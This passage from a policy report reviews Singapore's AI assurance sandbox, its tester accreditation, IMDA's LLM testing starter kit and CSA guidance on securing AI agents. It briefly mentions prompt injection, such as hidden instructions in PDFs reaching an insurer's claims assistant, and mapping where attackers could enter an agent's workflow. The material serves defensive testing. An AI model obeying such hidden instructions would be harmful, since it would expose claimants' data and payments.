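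The testers had a commercial interest in the results. Vulcan, for example, sells safeguards as well as tests, so it benefits when a test finds weak safeguards. This doesn't make its findings wrong, and the example of the Chinese prompt is easy to understand and worth checking elsewhere. But IMDA and the foundation did not ask to see the test results, and the sandbox's rules keep these between the operator and the tester, so outsiders can't easily check what a pair reports.

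The pilot also had no comparison group of similar applications without outside tests, so it can't show that testing prevented any attacks. It didn't have two firms test the same application for the same risks either. Changi Airport had two testers, but they mostly looked for different problems. Some participants wanted standards that would make two testers reach the same result on the same system, and a trial comparing two firms' results on the same application and risks would be a useful next step.

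Some evidence suggests that operators found the tests worthwhile. The AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* shows that Changi General Hospital, Fourtitude.ai and the IT company NCS all took part again in 2026, each with a different tester.

### The sandbox and later guidance

The sandbox gives more attention to security than the pilot did. *Singapore expands AI assurance pilot to test AI agents, detect prompt injections* (Siew, 2025) reported that IMDA was adding agents, data leakage and prompt injection to the sandbox's scope. Partners now agree on commercial terms and have three months to finish the test and write a case study. The regulators don't certify the application, so an operator can't present its participation as official approval.

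By May 2026 the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications, according to the AI Verify Foundation (2026). This figure appears to include the pilot's 17, which would leave 13 from the sandbox's first ten months. At that rate, the programme can produce useful examples but can test only a tiny share of the applications in use.

In May, Singapore also announced an accreditation programme for AI testing firms. Accreditation could help the insurer find a competent tester, which is hard when anyone can claim to do red teaming. The insurer would still have to check that the contract covers its own risks, such as hidden instructions in PDFs.

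Operators that want to run their own tests can use IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide that reached version 1.0 in January. IMDA based it partly on the pilot and consulted more than 60 companies. The 2025 draft covered four risks, which were invented facts, undesirable content, data disclosure and adversarial attacks. *Lessons from IMDA's LLM Testing Starter Kit*, by the software company Spritle, lists bias in decisions as a fifth. The foundation also offers free testing tools through its open-source Project Moonshot.

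The Cyber Security Agency (CSA) gives more specific guidance on agents. Its *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), released on 17 June after a public consultation, adds to its 2024 guidelines on securing AI systems. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) confirms that this version is final and its measures are voluntary. The agency advises operators to map an agent's workflow and look for points where an attacker could get in. Operators should also assess how much the agent can do without a person's approval, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *CSA Releases Addendum on Securing Agentic AI*.

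The insurer's map would trace the claimant's email through the PDF reader and the model to the claims database, the payment system and the outgoing mailbox. The insurer could give an outside tester this map on the first day, so the tester spends the paid hours on attacks rather than working out how the assistant is built.
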